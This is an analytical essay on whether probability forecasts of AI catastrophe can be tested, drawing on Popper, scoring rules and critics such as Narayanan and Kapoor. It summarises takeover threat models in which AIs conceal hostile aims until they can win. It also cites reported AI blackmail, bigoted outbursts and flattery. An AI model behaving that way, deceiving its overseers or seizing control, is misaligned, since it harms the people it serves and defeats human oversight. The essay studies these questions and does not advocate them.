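# Can a forecast such as "10% chance of AI catastrophe in ten years" be proved wrong, and do concrete scenarios help?

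## What "10% in ten years" claims, and what testing it would mean

Researchers and executives who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) often express that worry as P(doom), the probability they give to AI causing human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. These numbers appear in interviews, lectures and news reports, and people disagree about whether any event could prove one wrong.

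Paul Christiano gave a prominent recent example. He heads the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. In a November podcast interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked him about the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity. Christiano replied that the coming year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly worse than 10% if developers went full speed without precautions that slowed them down. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen and not for the board.

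A week earlier, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, Christiano had put the chance of AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of takeover, in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" on Earth as humans do now. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including Donald Trump, would be as ineffective as a private person trying to stop the US military. The definition does not require deaths, although Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die.

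Christiano's coin-flip estimate depends on a condition that news reports word differently. *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave it as labs failing to take "proactive steps", which is the outlet's phrase. In the longer quotation in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”* (Wilkins, 2026), Christiano is talking about building AI "as quickly as we can, in the easiest way we can". A lab that takes a few proactive steps and still races could meet the second wording but not the first. Christiano also said that companies like OpenAI are not going to build as fast as they can (Dellinger, 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Tells Audience an AI Accident Is the Most Likely*), so the coin flip describes a scenario he does not quite expect. He called the risk under realistic policy responses "exceptionally high" and gave no number.

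Two months earlier, he had published lower figures in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026): a 4% risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over one year and 15% over three, all things considered. It is hard to tell whether he had changed his mind by November. "More like 10% than 1%" is a remark about orders of magnitude, and 4% is nearer to 10% than to 1% as a ratio (10 is two and a half times 4, and 4 is four times 1). The coin flip doesn't contradict the 15% either, because only the coin flip is conditional on full-speed development. Someone who held both views would have to put the chance of full-speed development at 30% or less, since half of 30% is 15%.

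### Event, deadline and condition

Other people's forecasts differ from Christiano's in what they predict, often more than in the percentages. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, gave a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within ten years, without proper safeguards. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) puts his figure at over 10%. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave one in three for the same event and period, and added "It depends on what we do next", according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026).

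Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, chose a much broader event and a much shorter period. In a post that Dellinger quotes, he gave a chance of maybe 20% that within a year AI misalignment (AI systems acting on goals their developers did not intend) would prevent people from going about life normally. His examples were the reader being dead or enslaved, or living through a major war or the release of a bioweapon.

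Many of the best-known estimates have no deadline, at least as journalists repeat them. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* lists 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome" from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the article, some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society.

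Two people can thus say "10%" and mean very different levels of risk. A steady risk of 10% a year compounds to 65% over ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰), whereas 10% over ten years is about 1% a year. Hubinger's event is also narrower than Christiano's, since it excludes a takeover that leaves most people alive.

Without a deadline, the forecaster never has to concede, because the disaster could still happen the next year. If the event is vague, people can argue afterwards about whether it happened. Christiano's definition is fuller than most, but it depends on what would happen if somebody tried to stop the AI systems, and observers might dispute that for some time before anyone tried. A conditional forecast works like a bet that the parties call off if the condition fails, so if developers slow down, nobody can score the coin-flip forecast, whatever follows. "Proper safeguards" has no agreed test,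 so a defender of Hubinger's number could attribute a safe decade to safeguards, and a critic could deny that they were proper ones.

These parts are easily lost in retelling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, a commentary sympathetic to the warning, keeps the condition of full speed but gives the 50% without its three-year limit. Wilkins applies the 50% to "the next year or so" and attributes Shlegeris's 20% to Christiano, so a reader who used that article to check Christiano's record would be checking a forecast he never made.

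### Credence and frequency

Even when the forecast is fully specified, "10%" can be either a frequency or a credence. A frequency is a share of cases that someone can count. If one in ten houses on a flood plain has flooded in the past decade, an insurer can use that count to say that such a house has a 10% chance of flooding in a decade. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. A doctor who has never seen a particular combination of symptoms may still be 10% confident of a diagnosis.

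Figures for AI catastrophe are credences. Forecasters can't calculate them by counting outcomes in a reference class, a set of similar past cases, because we know of no past civilisations that built superhuman AI. Christiano describes the September percentages as "a way of stating my subjective beliefs" and of conveying roughly how big the problem is, and he doesn't claim to have a model that produces precise or stable estimates.

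An insurer's 10% is wrong if the houses flood more or less often than that. Christiano's 10% reports a state of mind, so it cannot be wrong in quite the same way, but it can still be a bad guide to the world. To show that it is, a critic needs to find a fault in the reasoning behind it or have some way of comparing credences with events.

### Popper's difficulty

The philosopher Karl Popper faced the logical side of this problem in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934 in German, 1959 in English). He held that a scientific claim must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would refute it. A black swan would refute "All swans are white," but no sequence of tosses would refute "This coin has a one-half chance of landing heads." Even a thousand heads in a row would be possible under that hypothesis, though extremely improbable. The same is true of every probability strictly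 between 0 and 1. Popper could hardly dismiss all such statements as unscientific, since much of physics consists of them.

He proposed that scientists should reject a probability statement when they observe frequencies that would be extremely improbable if it were true, and can reproduce the result. Logic does not require this rule, but scientists adopt it as a convention because without it they could never reject any probability statement. Statistical significance tests rest on a similar convention, often with a threshold of 5%.

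The rule works well on a long series of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 100 independent events a 10% chance each, and none of them happens. If 10% were right, the chance of that would be 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about one in 38,000, so a statistician would reject the 10%.

Popper's rule is of little use for testing a lone 10% forecast. If Hubinger's ten years pass without extinction, that outcome had a probability of 90% under the forecast. If extinction comes, it had a probability of 10%, and one-in-ten events happen all the time. So under Popper's rule even the catastrophe would not prove the forecast wrong, though critics sometimes complain that only the catastrophe could. A single event can refute only an extreme forecast. Extinction would count heavily against a forecast of one in a million, and survival past a fixed date would count heavily against Yampolskiy's 99.99%, if that figure had a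 date.

Popper's rule also requires a series of events. In 1934 he understood probabilities as frequencies in long sequences, so he took the probability of one throw of a die to describe the sequence the throw belongs to. (His later theory, which treats probability as the propensity of a physical set-up to produce a result, does allow probabilities for single events.) Human extinction doesn't belong to any obvious sequence, and nobody could reproduce it.

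### Scoring ten forecasts, and scoring one

As a partial remedy, forecasters can group unrelated events that one person gave the same probability. An election, a product launch and a volcanic eruption are each unique, but they belong in the same group if the person gave each a 10% chance. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events in each group happen. About one in ten of a well-calibrated person's 10% forecasts come true.

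Calibration does not measure how informative forecasts are, so forecasting tournaments also use scores. The Brier score is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Its sign is reversed here so that, on both scores, lower is better and zero is perfect.

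A forecaster answers ten everyday questions, such as whether a bill will pass by June or whether a company will report a profit, giving five of the events a probability of 80% and the other five 20%. Four of the first five events happen and one of the second five does, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The forecaster is on the right side of 50% eight times, for a Brier penalty of 0.04 each time, and on the wrong side twice, for 0.64 each time, which gives an average of 0.16. Two rivals answer the same questions. One says 50% to everything, and the other leans the same way as the first forecaster but says 99% and 1%.

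| Forecasts given | Average Brier penalty | Average logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or 20% | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 50% on everything | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 99% or 1% | 0.196 | 0.929 |

The rival who said 50% to everything is also perfectly calibrated, since five of the ten events happened, but scores worse than the first forecaster because those forecasts didn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones. The overconfident rival comes second on the Brier score and last on the logarithmic score, which penalizes misplaced near-certainty much more severely.

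Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters expect their best score when they state their honest credence. Under the Brier score, a forecaster whose credence is q and who announces p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This equals q(1 − q) + (p − q)², and the second term is zero only when p = q, so exaggerating a danger or playing it down worsens the expected score.

Applied to a single forecast of catastrophe, the same formulas give these penalties:

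| Forecast | Brier, no catastrophe | Brier, catastrophe | Logarithmic, no catastrophe | Logarithmic, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.9801 | 0.010 | 4.605 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | 0.105 | 2.303 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

If no catastrophe happens by the deadline, the lower forecast always scores better, and a forecast of 0% scores perfectly. That is only weak evidence that the lower forecast was more accurate, because the score from a single trial mostly reflects luck. Suppose someone spins the cylinder of a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded, pulls the trigger once and survives. A forecast of 0% chance of death would outscore the correct forecast of one in six. Extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts, but after any other catastrophe, a 10% forecast would beat a 1% forecast by a wide margin on the logarithmic score.

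### Meaning, testing and policy

People arguing over P(doom) often confuse three questions: whether such a number means anything, whether anyone can test it, and whether it should guide policy. The answer can be yes to one and no to another.

A credence can have a definite meaning without any frequency behind it. A person who gives catastrophe a 10% chance is as confident of it as of drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Anyone can also check today whether a person's credences are consistent with one another. For example, a takeover can't be less likely within three years than within one. Christiano's September estimates, 4% within one year and 15% within three, pass this test and also imply that the risk rises after the first year. A steady 4% a year would give 11.5% over three years, so 15% implies about 6% a year in the second and third. That fits the remark in the Toronto lectures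 that much of the risk lies further out.

Doubts about where a number comes from are separate from doubts about whether it means anything. Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who hosts those lectures, has put the risk at 10% to 20%, and Axios quotes him as saying that people who give such estimates are "just giving you their gut feeling". The two statements are consistent, because a gut feeling can be expressed as a probability. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess but still judges doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, a comparison that would make no sense if these probabilities meant nothing.

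Whether a forecast can be tested depends on how clearly the forecaster states it, how extreme the probability is, and how many comparable forecasts there are. Even with a clear event and a firm date, a 10% forecast of AI catastrophe is too moderate for one outcome to refute, and there are no comparable forecasts to test it with.

Whether a forecast should guide policy is a separate question from whether it can be tested, because people regularly act on probabilities that nobody has tested. A patient considering a new operation, for example, relies on the surgeon's judgement of the risk. Some critics reply that governments need a better justification than a forecaster's opinion, because they impose their decisions on everyone. But even a thoroughly tested probability would not settle policy, since officials would still need to know what each option costs and how far it would lower the risk.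 For that purpose, Christiano's conditional figure is more useful than the 15%, which already includes a guess about how everyone will behave. The conditional figure is also harder to test, because a government that took the warning seriously would try to prevent the condition from being met.

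## The view that catastrophe claims cannot be tested

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make the fullest case for demanding more than a forecaster's opinion, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments acting on estimates of the risk of AI extinction, though not to giving a unique event a probability or to making such estimates as an academic exercise. A government that stops companies from releasing AI models openly owes an explanation to the companies and to everyone who would have used the models, whereas a tipster who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby owes nobody one, since readers can ignore the odds. The only explanation the government can give is the one the forecaster supplied. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit freedom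 because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

They then ask how a forecaster might convince a sceptic. The forecaster could point to how often similar events have happened, deduce the probability from a well-supported theory, or ask to be trusted because of a good forecasting record. They think none of these works for AI extinction.

### Why asteroids are different

Past frequencies work well for car insurers. An estimate of one driver's risk might shift by 20% or so depending on which other drivers the insurer compares them with, which is small enough for insurers to tolerate. Political events are harder to classify. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, noted that no country had left the eurozone by 2015, but that a Greek exit could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion.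 For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, none of these helps resolve forecasters' main uncertainties, which are whether developers will build superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) and whether they will lose control of it.

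Scientists can estimate the chance that an asteroid will destroy a civilisation, although nobody has seen that happen either. They have observed thousands of small impacts and can model how impacts become rarer as their energy rises, then extrapolate to impacts larger than any on record. They use nuclear weapons tests and some physics to calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin global agriculture. The chance of catastrophe is then the chance of an impact above that size. Other scientists can examine each step without waiting for the disaster.

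Nobody has worked out a comparable chain of reasoning for AI. Some researchers estimate how much computation human-level AI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as the human brain, which requires further assumptions about the brain. Even a correct estimate would help predict only when such AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

A reader who commented on the essay pointed out another difference. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid as if nobody will act, and that is the useful figure. If they included human action, the risk might fall to almost nothing, because people would probably try to deflect a large asteroid, and someone might then wrongly conclude that nobody needs to prepare a deflection mission. AI has no such baseline, because people create it and companies try to make it controllable simply to have a product that works. Christiano tries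 to define a baseline with his condition of full-speed development, and his attempt shows how hard that is.

### Forecasters' records

If neither frequencies nor theory can support a forecast, a forecaster can still appeal to past success. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone with a superb record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because a good record on elections isn't evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. They think the same is true of AI extinction, which is unlike any event forecasters have been scored on. Talented people also disagree widely about the risk. In a 2022 tournament, the higher estimates among AI experts were at least 100 times the lower ones among superforecasters, people with top records in earlier tournaments.

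Long deadlines also make forecasts hard to test, but reciprocal scoring partly solves this problem. Forecasters earn points for predicting one another's forecasts, so nobody has to wait for the event. Researchers found that this worked as well as ordinary scoring on some questions, such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept those results but doubt that the method suits forecasts of human extinction from AI. It relies on forecasters getting closer to the truth, and so to one another, when they work harder. Where there is little evidence to find, they may score better by copying the published median from the last tournament.

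### Two forecasters, F and G

Narayanan and Kapoor's most technical argument concerns rare events. In their example, forecasters F and G each answer a long list of questions about events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F states every true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, even for an event whose true chance is one in a million. They find that each forecaster must make on the order of 100 million forecasts before F has a 95% chance of the better average score under the logarithmic rule, and on the order of a trillion under the Brier rule.

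The numbers are so large because F's advantage is tiny. Call G's floor ε, here 0.01. When the true probability p is below ε, F's expected Brier penalty is lower than G's by (ε − p)². Only one question in a hundred is of this kind, and averaging over all questions gives F a lead of ε³/3, or about 0.0000003 per question. Under the logarithmic score the lead is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Luck makes the scores vary far more than that. For F to come out ahead 95% of the time, the expected lead has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the difference between the two averages. The number of questions needed is therefore

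N = 1.645² × (variance of the difference on one question) ÷ (lead per question)².

Narayanan and Kapoor use only the powers of ε, which gives 1/ε⁴ = 10⁸ and 1/ε⁶ = 10¹². Including the constants gives about 2 billion and 2 trillion.

This calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events. More of F's events than G's may happen to have unlikely outcomes, and this luck affects their scores far more than the difference in skill does. If they answer the same questions, as people in a tournament usually do, their forecasts and scores are identical on 99% of them, so the luck on those questions cancels out. The variance of the difference in scores falls from about 0.5 to about ε²/4 under the logarithmic score, and from about 0.08 to about ε⁴/3 under the Brier score. The formula then gives roughly 10.8/ε² for the logarithmic score and 8.1/ε² for the Brier score.

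| | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| F's average lead per question | 0.000025 | 0.0000003 |
| Questions needed, different events | about 2 billion | about 2 trillion |
| Questions needed, same events | about 108,000 | about 81,000 |

Out of 100,000 shared questions, about 1,000 concern events with a true probability below 1%, and about five of those events happen. Under the logarithmic score, F gains around 5 points in total on the 995 that don't happen and loses about half a point on each of the five that do. F's expected lead is 2.5 points, but G would finish ahead if a few more of the events happened.

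No two people have answered anywhere near 100,000 of the same questions. Still, Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in calling this kind of bias undetectable. Only the thousand or so questions on which F goes below 1% matter, so an organiser could run a tournament on long shots alone. Larger errors can be detected with fewer questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 independent events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none of them will happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, low enough for a statistician to reject them. But the questions would have to be about things like bank failures and freak storms. Doing well on them would show skill with ordinary long shots, and a sceptic could repeat the point about elections and aliens.

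If nobody can check forecasts of AI extinction, a shared bias could last indefinitely, whereas election forecasters who always favoured incumbents would be found out within a few elections. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are too high, partly because AI research attracts people who believe AI will change the world, and forecasting attracts people worried about extinction. They also blame the scoring rules. A forecaster who is unsure of the true risk gets the best expected score by stating the mean of the possible values, which can be well above the median. If the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%, the median is 0.1% and the mean is about 3.4%. But the mean is not inflated here, because someone in that position should expect the event 3.4% of the time and bet accordingly. The worry about who becomes a forecaster is more serious, although it shows only that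 a bias is likely, not how large it is.

### "Not Even Wrong"

The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* (2026) extends the objection from policy to the probability estimates themselves. It contrasts P(doom) with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant who used parish death records in 1662 to work out that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before the age of six. If Graunt had doubled the figure, the records would have shown that he was wrong, but there are no comparable records for checking someone who raises a P(doom) from 5% to 7.5% after thinking of a new way for AI to go wrong.

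The Cosmos Institute cites the philosopher Alan Hájek, who argued that the reference class problem affects every interpretation of probability when people apply it to a single event. On this view, a defender cannot avoid the problem by saying that the forecast, unlike Graunt's figure, is a degree of belief. People still have to decide what sort of event they are considering before they settle on a credence. Someone who sees AI extinction as a case of new technology going wrong may start from a low number, since most new technologies have not come close to killing everyone, while someone who sees it as a change in which species is the most intelligent may start much higher. Both can reason consistently, and neither has a principled way to show that the other chose the wrong description.

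Hájek's argument also applies to estimates that the critics regard as sound. A driver belongs to the class of people in one city, the class of people with one model of car, and many others, all with different accident rates. So the argument can't by itself show that P(doom) is worse than an insurer's estimate. But an insurer who picks a poor class loses money and learns from it. The Cosmos Institute judges whether a probability is useful by whether the world can correct it in this way.

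Taken strictly, the test excludes too much. One pull of the trigger can't prove the one-in-six forecast for the revolver wrong, yet the forecast is informative because it follows from how revolvers work. A forecast that nobody can check directly may still be useful if it rests on a well-tested theory. The Cosmos Institute sees no such theory for AI. During the Covid pandemic, epidemiologists had models that predicted deaths from hospitalisation rates, and they could compare the predictions with actual deaths. Researchers can establish that an AI system deceives people under laboratory conditions, but nobody has a model for calculating the probability of extinction from such findings. The institute therefore argues that an estimate of 15% could match the true risk only by luck.

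### A theory without early predictions

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that developers who use anything like today's training methods will produce AIs with preferences very different from human ones. They argue that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing what they want. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that nobody can test this theory. They have a stake in the answer because they founded Mechanize, an AI company, and do work that, they report, critics expect to destroy the world.

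Barnett and colleagues want to know what Yudkowsky and Soares's theory predicts about the AIs that already exist. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for a murderous superintelligence as evidence, but they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it has no consequences for any system before the fatal one. They also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about AI long before chatbots, did not foresee that AI with today's command of language would be easy to make friendly. When such AI appeared, Yudkowsky and Soares maintained that their theory had been compatible with it all along.

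Yudkowsky and Soares do cite existing systems in their online appendix. They list six kinds of bad behaviour that they say one would expect from AIs with alien drives, including blackmail by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, antisemitic outbursts by the chatbot Grok and a spell of extreme flattery by ChatGPT after an update. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, bigotry and flattery are familiar human behaviour, so the list is better evidence that AIs have picked up human drives. They also think the theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, which people rarely, if ever, catch them doing.

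These replies undercut the charge that the theory is untestable. If the good behaviour of current AIs counts against the theory, then the theory does predict something about them. A better complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares did not say in advance which behaviour would count against their theory, so each side can interpret the evidence its own way.

Yudkowsky and Soares say chatbots behave well because companies train them repeatedly until they sound friendly, so friendly words are weak evidence of what the chatbots are like underneath. Barnett and colleagues object that the same reasoning could apply to anybody. A coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. The cookies can't rule that out, but the idea is implausible without specific evidence.

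An earlier dialogue by Yudkowsky, *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology* (2024), gives an opposing example. A spokesman for a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money, boasts that everyone who withdrew after two years received 144% of what they put in. The record is genuine, and an honest fund could have the same one. Investors should be suspicious because they know from elsewhere that reliable returns of 20% a year are extremely hard to earn and that swindlers have good reason to pay out at first.

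The observations in both the cookie and Ponzi scheme examples fit an innocent explanation and a sinister one, so people judge them by experience. Colleagues with cookies are nearly always harmless, while funds with such steady returns are often fraudulent. Nobody has comparable experience of AIs that behaved well while they were weak and then became superintelligent, so an argument about theory still depends on the reference class that Narayanan and Kapoor could not find.

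### Endpoints and paths

Critics who ask for early predictions are often told that the outcome of a process can be easier to predict than the path to it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an ice cube dropped into a glass of hot water, in a passage Quirk quotes in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, a largely favourable review of their book. Nobody can calculate where each molecule will be ten minutes later, but anybody can predict that the ice will melt. They call the first a "hard call" and the second an "easy call", and they count human extinction by superhuman AI among the easy calls. Their book includes a detailed story of an AI takeover, but *Resources for Part II*, on the book's website, presents the story as one possible path and explains that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path when many paths lead to it.

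Yudkowsky's dialogue makes the related point that a claim with a deadline is easier to refute but not therefore more believable. The spokesman promises that investors will certainly get their money back in two years, and calls the sceptic's theory unfalsifiable because the sceptic won't promise that the scheme will collapse by then. Similarly, one toss could refute the claim that a coin found in the street always lands heads, but the coin is more likely to be fair.

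An outcome is easier to predict when different paths lead to it. Nobody can predict the minute in which a radioactive atom with a one-minute half-life will decay, but the chance that it survives an hour is one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in a billion billion. In weather forecasting, by contrast, small errors in measuring today's atmosphere grow with time. A forecast for ten days ahead is therefore worse than one for three days ahead, and nobody should trust a forecaster who claims to know about the tenth day but not the third.

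Even when many paths lead to the same outcome, a good theory usually predicts something about the stages in between. A melting ice cube, for example, shrinks and cools the water around it. An astronomer who predicts that an asteroid will hit the Earth can also predict where telescopes will find it next week, and an epidemiologist who expects millions of infections within five months will also have an estimate for the second month. People trust the prediction that ice will melt because they have often seen it happen and because thermodynamics has passed many other tests. A prediction about superintelligent AI has no such support, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to show by argument that the paths lead to the same outcome.

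Quirk searched the book for its easy calls. They include that someone in 1975 could have known that future chess programs would not throw away their queens, and that someone in 2006 could have known that a superintelligence would be able to predict how certain proteins fold. These calls are about what AI will be able to do, but extinction also depends on what AIs will want. Quirk agrees that AI will far surpass people and could defeat them, but is less persuaded that it would decide to. The list also includes an easy call that failed. In 1972 anyone would have expected Vesna Vulović to die when the airliner she was on crashed, but she survived.

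In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the distinction to the distant future. They find it fairly easy to predict that someone will eventually harness the energy of the stars, but very hard to predict for what purpose. Whether people survive may depend on that purpose. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that they don't need to know it, because an AI's preferences are so unlikely to match human ones that almost any of them would be fatal. The ice melts because nearly every arrangement of the molecules at that temperature is liquid. Extinction is an easy call in the same sense only if nearly every AI that training could produce would be deadly. Barnett and colleagues deny this. They argue that training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, while evolution could shape human motives only through genes, so developers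 have much finer control over what an AI will want.

Yudkowsky and Soares also expect few useful tests along the way, because engineers can test their methods only on AIs too weak to resist correction but need them to work on AIs that could kill everyone. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, early AIs reveal hostile plans until companies train them to stop, later ones are clever enough to hide their aims, and the last ones act once they calculate that they would win. During the hiding stage, a dangerous AI would look just like a safe one. A reader of Barnett and colleagues' essay defended this kind of reasoning on the Effective Altruism Forum. If a danger arises only in very capable systems, the reader argued, it is silly to dismiss a logical argument for it because weaker systems have not shown it.

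Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect a sharp boundary. Microsoft would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AIs to spend a long time in a similar position while developers find and fix problems, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5. If they are right, researchers will be able to test the pessimistic theory on increasingly powerful systems, whereas on Yudkowsky and Soares's view the most important test comes too late to be useful.

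### Falsifiable compared with what?

Some participants in online forums about AI risk say that "unfalsifiable" can describe only a pair of rival theories, not a single theory. If pessimists and optimists expect the same observations until the last moment, then no evidence before that moment favours either side, and the optimistic theory is no better tested than the pessimistic one.

Others use "falsifiable" as Popper did, which allows one of two rival claims to be falsifiable and the other not. Compare "A great earthquake will one day strike this city" with "No great earthquake will ever strike this city". One great earthquake would refute the second claim, but no number of quiet years could refute the first. The other camp can answer that quiet years are still evidence against the first claim. If believers in the earthquake give it a 1% chance each year, they give a quiet century a probability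 of 37%, while sceptics give it 100%, so a quiet century should move an undecided person towards the sceptics.

The two camps use the same word for different things. For probabilities, comparing rival forecasts is more useful, because a forecast such as 10% can never be falsifiable in Popper's sense. Oddly, "AI will never wipe out humanity" is falsifiable by his definition, even though nobody would be alive to see it refuted.

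If confident pessimists became confident by observing events, then other events would have made them less confident. Suppose someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% would go up to 90% if an experiment came out one way, and thinks the opposite result equally likely. To be consistent, they must be ready to drop to 70% on the opposite result, because the average of the two possible later credences has to equal the present one. So a pessimist whose confidence rose with the evidence has a testable view, and should be able to name the evidence that would have lowered it. Some pessimists may have been convinced by argument alone, as a mathematician becomes sure of a theorem without observing anything. But other mathematicians can check a proof line by line, and Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables and analogies without clearly laying out their premises.

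### Who has to justify their number

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject policies that restrict AI development. Their doubts about probabilities don't support this conclusion on their own, because if nobody can justify 10%, nobody can justify 0.01% either. A reader of their essay objected that uncertainty applies to both sides, and pointed out that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say such restrictions are likely to increase the risk of extinction. With that claim, they are comparing the probability of extinction under two policies, and they leave the argument for it to a later essay. They also compare levels of risk by number when they remark that a P(doom) of 15%, which Lina Khan called techno-optimistic when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, is about a thousand times too high for that label.

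Narayanan and Kapoor answer the charge of one-sidedness by arguing that the burden of proof falls on people who want governments to restrict freedom. Those people rely on high estimates, so they have to justify the estimates and respond to the suspicion that the figures are inflated. Narayanan and Kapoor would examine low estimates just as hard if anyone used them to argue for restrictions.

This is a coherent position about liberty, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller, just as acquitting someone for lack of evidence doesn't show that the person is innocent. The position is also weaker when one party's freedom endangers others, and most of the people who would die in an AI catastrophe have not agreed to the risk. In some such cases governments place the burden of proof on the producer. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Anyone deciding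 whether to treat AI developers the same way needs some idea of how dangerous AI is, so an appeal to the burden of proof can't replace an estimate of the risk.

A rough estimate is enough for some decisions. Suppose a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk, and officials consider its drawbacks as bad as a 0.01% chance of catastrophe. The measure is worth taking if the risk is above 0.1%, so they don't need to choose between estimates of 1% and 10%. If the drawbacks were a hundred times as bad, the measure would be worth taking only if the risk were above 10%, and the decision would depend on the disputed number. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is most persuasive for measures with such large drawbacks. They fear that officials could justify almost anything, including a halt to AI development, by multiplying even a small probability by billions of lives. They recommend policies that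 would do some good even if the risk were negligible. One could add that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high.

Both sets of critics prefer claims that can be checked against events. Narayanan and Kapoor favour forecasts of AI milestones, such as economic effects, and the Cosmos Institute favours experiments on how models behave. The institute wants governments to do without P(doom). It draws on the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where people can calculate the odds, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they can't. Governments already prepare for pandemics without an agreed probability for the next one. The institute suggests that they treat AI similarly, by funding several approaches at once, looking for cheap, reversible measures, and setting thresholds of observable harm. Officials who follow this advice would still have to decide how much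 to spend and where to set the thresholds, and those decisions depend on how likely they think a catastrophe is, even if they never write down a number.

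## The view that a catastrophe probability can be held to account

Defenders of catastrophe probabilities reply that if such decisions depend on an estimate anyway, officials should state it openly so that critics can examine it.

Frank Ramsey, a philosopher at Cambridge, developed this link between belief and action in *Truth and Probability* (1926). He measured beliefs by the bets a person would accept. Someone who gives people a 25% chance of landing on Mars by 2050 should be willing to buy or sell, for $25, a ticket that pays $100 if they do. Ramsey also argued that an opponent can make a certain profit from anyone whose credences break the rules of probability. If the same person gives a landing by 2040 a 30% chance, a trader can sell them a 2040 ticket for $30 and buy a 2050 ticket from them for $25, gaining $5. If people land by 2040, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If they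 land later but by 2050, the trader collects another $100. The trader cannot lose, because the person treated a landing by 2050 as less likely than one by 2040.

Ramsey's argument shows that credences should be consistent, not that they are accurate. An observer also cannot infer a probability from a decision alone. Officials who reject a safety measure may think the risk is tiny, or they may care little about what happens after they leave office.

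Critical rationalists, who follow Popper, deny that decisions need probabilities. *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology* recommends that people criticise the options, keep inventing better ones and choose whichever best survives the criticism. If more than one survives, they should keep criticising and inventing. But a committee with a deadline may have to stop while two options survive, such as compulsory licences for AI developers and voluntary testing. Its choice between them will probably depend on how likely its members think a disaster is.

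### Probabilities for one-off events

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends probabilities for unrepeatable events in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, partly on the grounds that percentages are clearer than words. Everybody accepts that an expert may call a Mars landing by 2050 "very unlikely". But reaching Pluto by then is also very unlikely, and reaching the Andromeda Galaxy is far less likely still. Experts would need more and more phrases to mark such differences, and listeners would have to guess what each one meant. Alexander adds that when superforecasters give events a figure like 23%, those events happen closer to 23% of the time than 20%.

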